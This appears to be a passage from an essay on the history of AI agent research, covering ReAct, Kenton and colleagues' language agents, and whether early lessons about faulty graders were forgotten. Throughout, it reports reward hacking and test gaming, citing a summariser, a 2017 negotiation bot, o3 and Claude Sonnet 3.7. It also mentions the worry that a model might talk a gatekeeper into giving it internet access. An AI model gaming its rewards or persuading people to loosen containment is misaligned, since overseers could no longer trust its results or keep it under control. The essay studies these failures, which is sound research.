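| With a fifth of the further training on human play | 8.1% |
| Without GPT-2's pretraining | 6.8% |
| With a much simpler language model | 5.5% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 1.8% |
| An earlier agent with hand-written rules | 5.6% |

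The prior from GPT-2's pretraining helped, but it was not enough. Removing reinforcement learning hurt performance far more than removing pretraining did. Even the full system needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned there didn't carry over to the next one.

According to Yao, the agent also needed to think in words before acting. He illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding $1 million. Picking at random is worth $500,000 on average. Adding 98 empty boxes reduces this to $10,000, and with infinitely many the expected value is zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because there are endless possible thoughts and none of them changes the world directly. For an agent without prior knowledge, allowing thoughts only makes the search harder. But pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of human reasoning, which helps it pick useful thoughts.

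This idea became ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking actions. Yao and his colleagues tested it partly on ALFWorld, a text version of the household chores in ALFRED, so an early benchmark helped to develop one of the basic methods for language model agents.

Researchers had the idea of using priors before they had models good enough to make it work, so Yao overstates his case when he writes that "no one paid any attention to priors". The World of Bits agents were first trained by imitation, Luketina and colleagues recommended pretrained language models in 2019, and Hill and colleagues used BERT in 2020.

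The change of method explains why many early techniques disappeared. A developer whose model has already learned what a ladder is doesn't need gated attention or a curriculum of gradually harder rooms. But the change doesn't explain why anyone would drop what the early researchers learned about graders. A detector that scores a failure as a success will do so however the agent learned English, and an agent with better priors may find that error sooner. Yao's *The Second Half* covers what made agents capable and doesn't discuss reward hacking.

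Yao does discuss evaluation, where he seems to have rediscovered an old lesson. He writes that most benchmarks give the agent a task and leave it alone until it finishes, whereas real users keep talking to an agent while it works. He names Chatbot Arena, which uses real people, and tau-bench, which simulates a user, as tests that depart from this setup. DeepMind had been testing its Playroom agents in live interaction with people since 2020. Yao doesn't mention this, but his essay is short and has no reference list, so he may well have known about it.

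### Models that only wrote text

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues divided alignment into two subjects, delegate agents and language agents. A delegate agent acts on a person's behalf, and earlier researchers had usually imagined it doing so in the physical world. A language agent, as the paper defines it, can only produce text. (In 2024, Yao used the same term for nearly the opposite, language models that do act.) Kenton and colleagues gave several reasons for working on text first: language models were improving quickly, digital products spread faster than physical ones, a model might be able to explain itself in words, and a system that can only write seemed easier to control.

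They also found "plenty of evidence" in delegate agents of what they called objective gaming, which includes reward gaming, but thought it was only just beginning to appear in systems that write. One of their examples was OpenAI's summarisation model, which after enough training scored highly with its reward model but badly with people. Another was a negotiating program from 2017 that practised against copies of itself. Its designers rewarded it for successful deals but forgot to require language that people could understand, so it developed a language that worked on earlier versions of itself but made no sense to humans.

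Kenton and colleagues drew on earlier evidence about agents that act, so their work gives little reason to think that the turn to text led researchers to put that evidence aside. They thought text was neglected because nearly all earlier work on alignment had assumed a delegate, but they still discuss the boat, the continuing feedback used in Atari, and agents that are uncertain about their own objective. They also point out a remedy that was hard to transfer to text. In a grid world, researchers can penalise an agent for side effects that would make future tasks harder, because they can list the possible tasks. It is much less clear how to measure whether a conversation has made future tasks harder.

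A more limited version of the suspicion is easier to defend, because some problems could hardly arise in the systems people were building. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests they used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Generating text made up 45.6% of them, answering open questions 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Chat was only 8.4%, so calling this a period of chatbots is slightly misleading. None of the named categories involved operating anything. A model that is only writing a story can't use a forbidden method to finish it or delete another team's files in the process. A model asked to summarise a text might come across a planted instruction, but it could do little harm by following it.

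The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI published its instruction hierarchy in 2024, when language models were reading search results and the output of tools. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that reinforcement learning had become much more important since 2022. He added that it had not been obvious beforehand that alignment would hold up as developers did more of it, because some of the failures people feared come from models that become agentic and learn their own goals. One of the early warning signs he lists is Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack test cases. In 2018, Leike had studied agents that exploit their rewards, and the subject became urgent for him again once language models were trained in a similar way.

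The idea that the focus on text delayed anything is still conjecture. Researchers may have waited until they had systems that showed the problem, which is often sensible. Better evidence would be a team that lost months on one of these problems because it didn't look for the answer in the early work, where it could have found it. None of these documents describes such a case.

Kenton and colleagues did expect the boundary between the two kinds of agent to blur. They noted that somebody could connect a text model to machinery, and they worried that a model might talk a human gatekeeper into giving it internet access. Developers ended up giving models browsers and command lines without being persuaded by them, because these tools made the models more useful.

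### Were the early results worth passing on?

Many people who build agents would say that it doesn't matter much who read what, because the early results came from toy worlds, the agents were too weak for their failures to mean much, and later researchers easily rediscovered anything important. Yao makes the first point in his thesis, where he argues that designers can write rules for a small, closed, artificial environment or let an agent overfit to it, and that the resulting methods are often hard to use elsewhere. Karpathy goes further and calls the years of reinforcement learning on games a "misstep".

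The Room-for-Room agent was mostly lost, so it revealed little about how a competent agent would treat directions. Some lessons also look easy to rediscover. METR found several of o3's hacks by checking scores that were too good to be true, and a researcher could think of that without having read the earlier work on robots.

OpenAI's experience with o3 also supports the sceptics. Its researchers knew reward hacking well and still couldn't prevent it, so a more careful reading of AGILE probably wouldn't have made much difference. They lacked a grader that stays accurate while a capable model is trained against it. The early researchers had one only in worlds small enough for a program to check every outcome.

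But the objection is strongest against the success rates, which depended on tiny vocabularies and simple rooms. It is weaker against findings about graders, because false positives can outnumber real successes whether the agent is moving a mug or editing code. Toy worlds also guided at least one researcher, since the experiment with hashed text took place in one and helped persuade Yao to work on something else.

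Some of the early findings are also more specific than the general warning that agents exploit their rewards. For example, Singh and colleagues found that people should check the cases a grader scores highest, rather than those it is least sure about. A developer can read that result in an afternoon, but rediscovering it means training agents against a faulty grader and noticing what went wrong. Nobody seems to have recorded how often language model developers have had to do that, so it is conjecture to say that forgetting the early findings caused a lot of extra work, or only a little.
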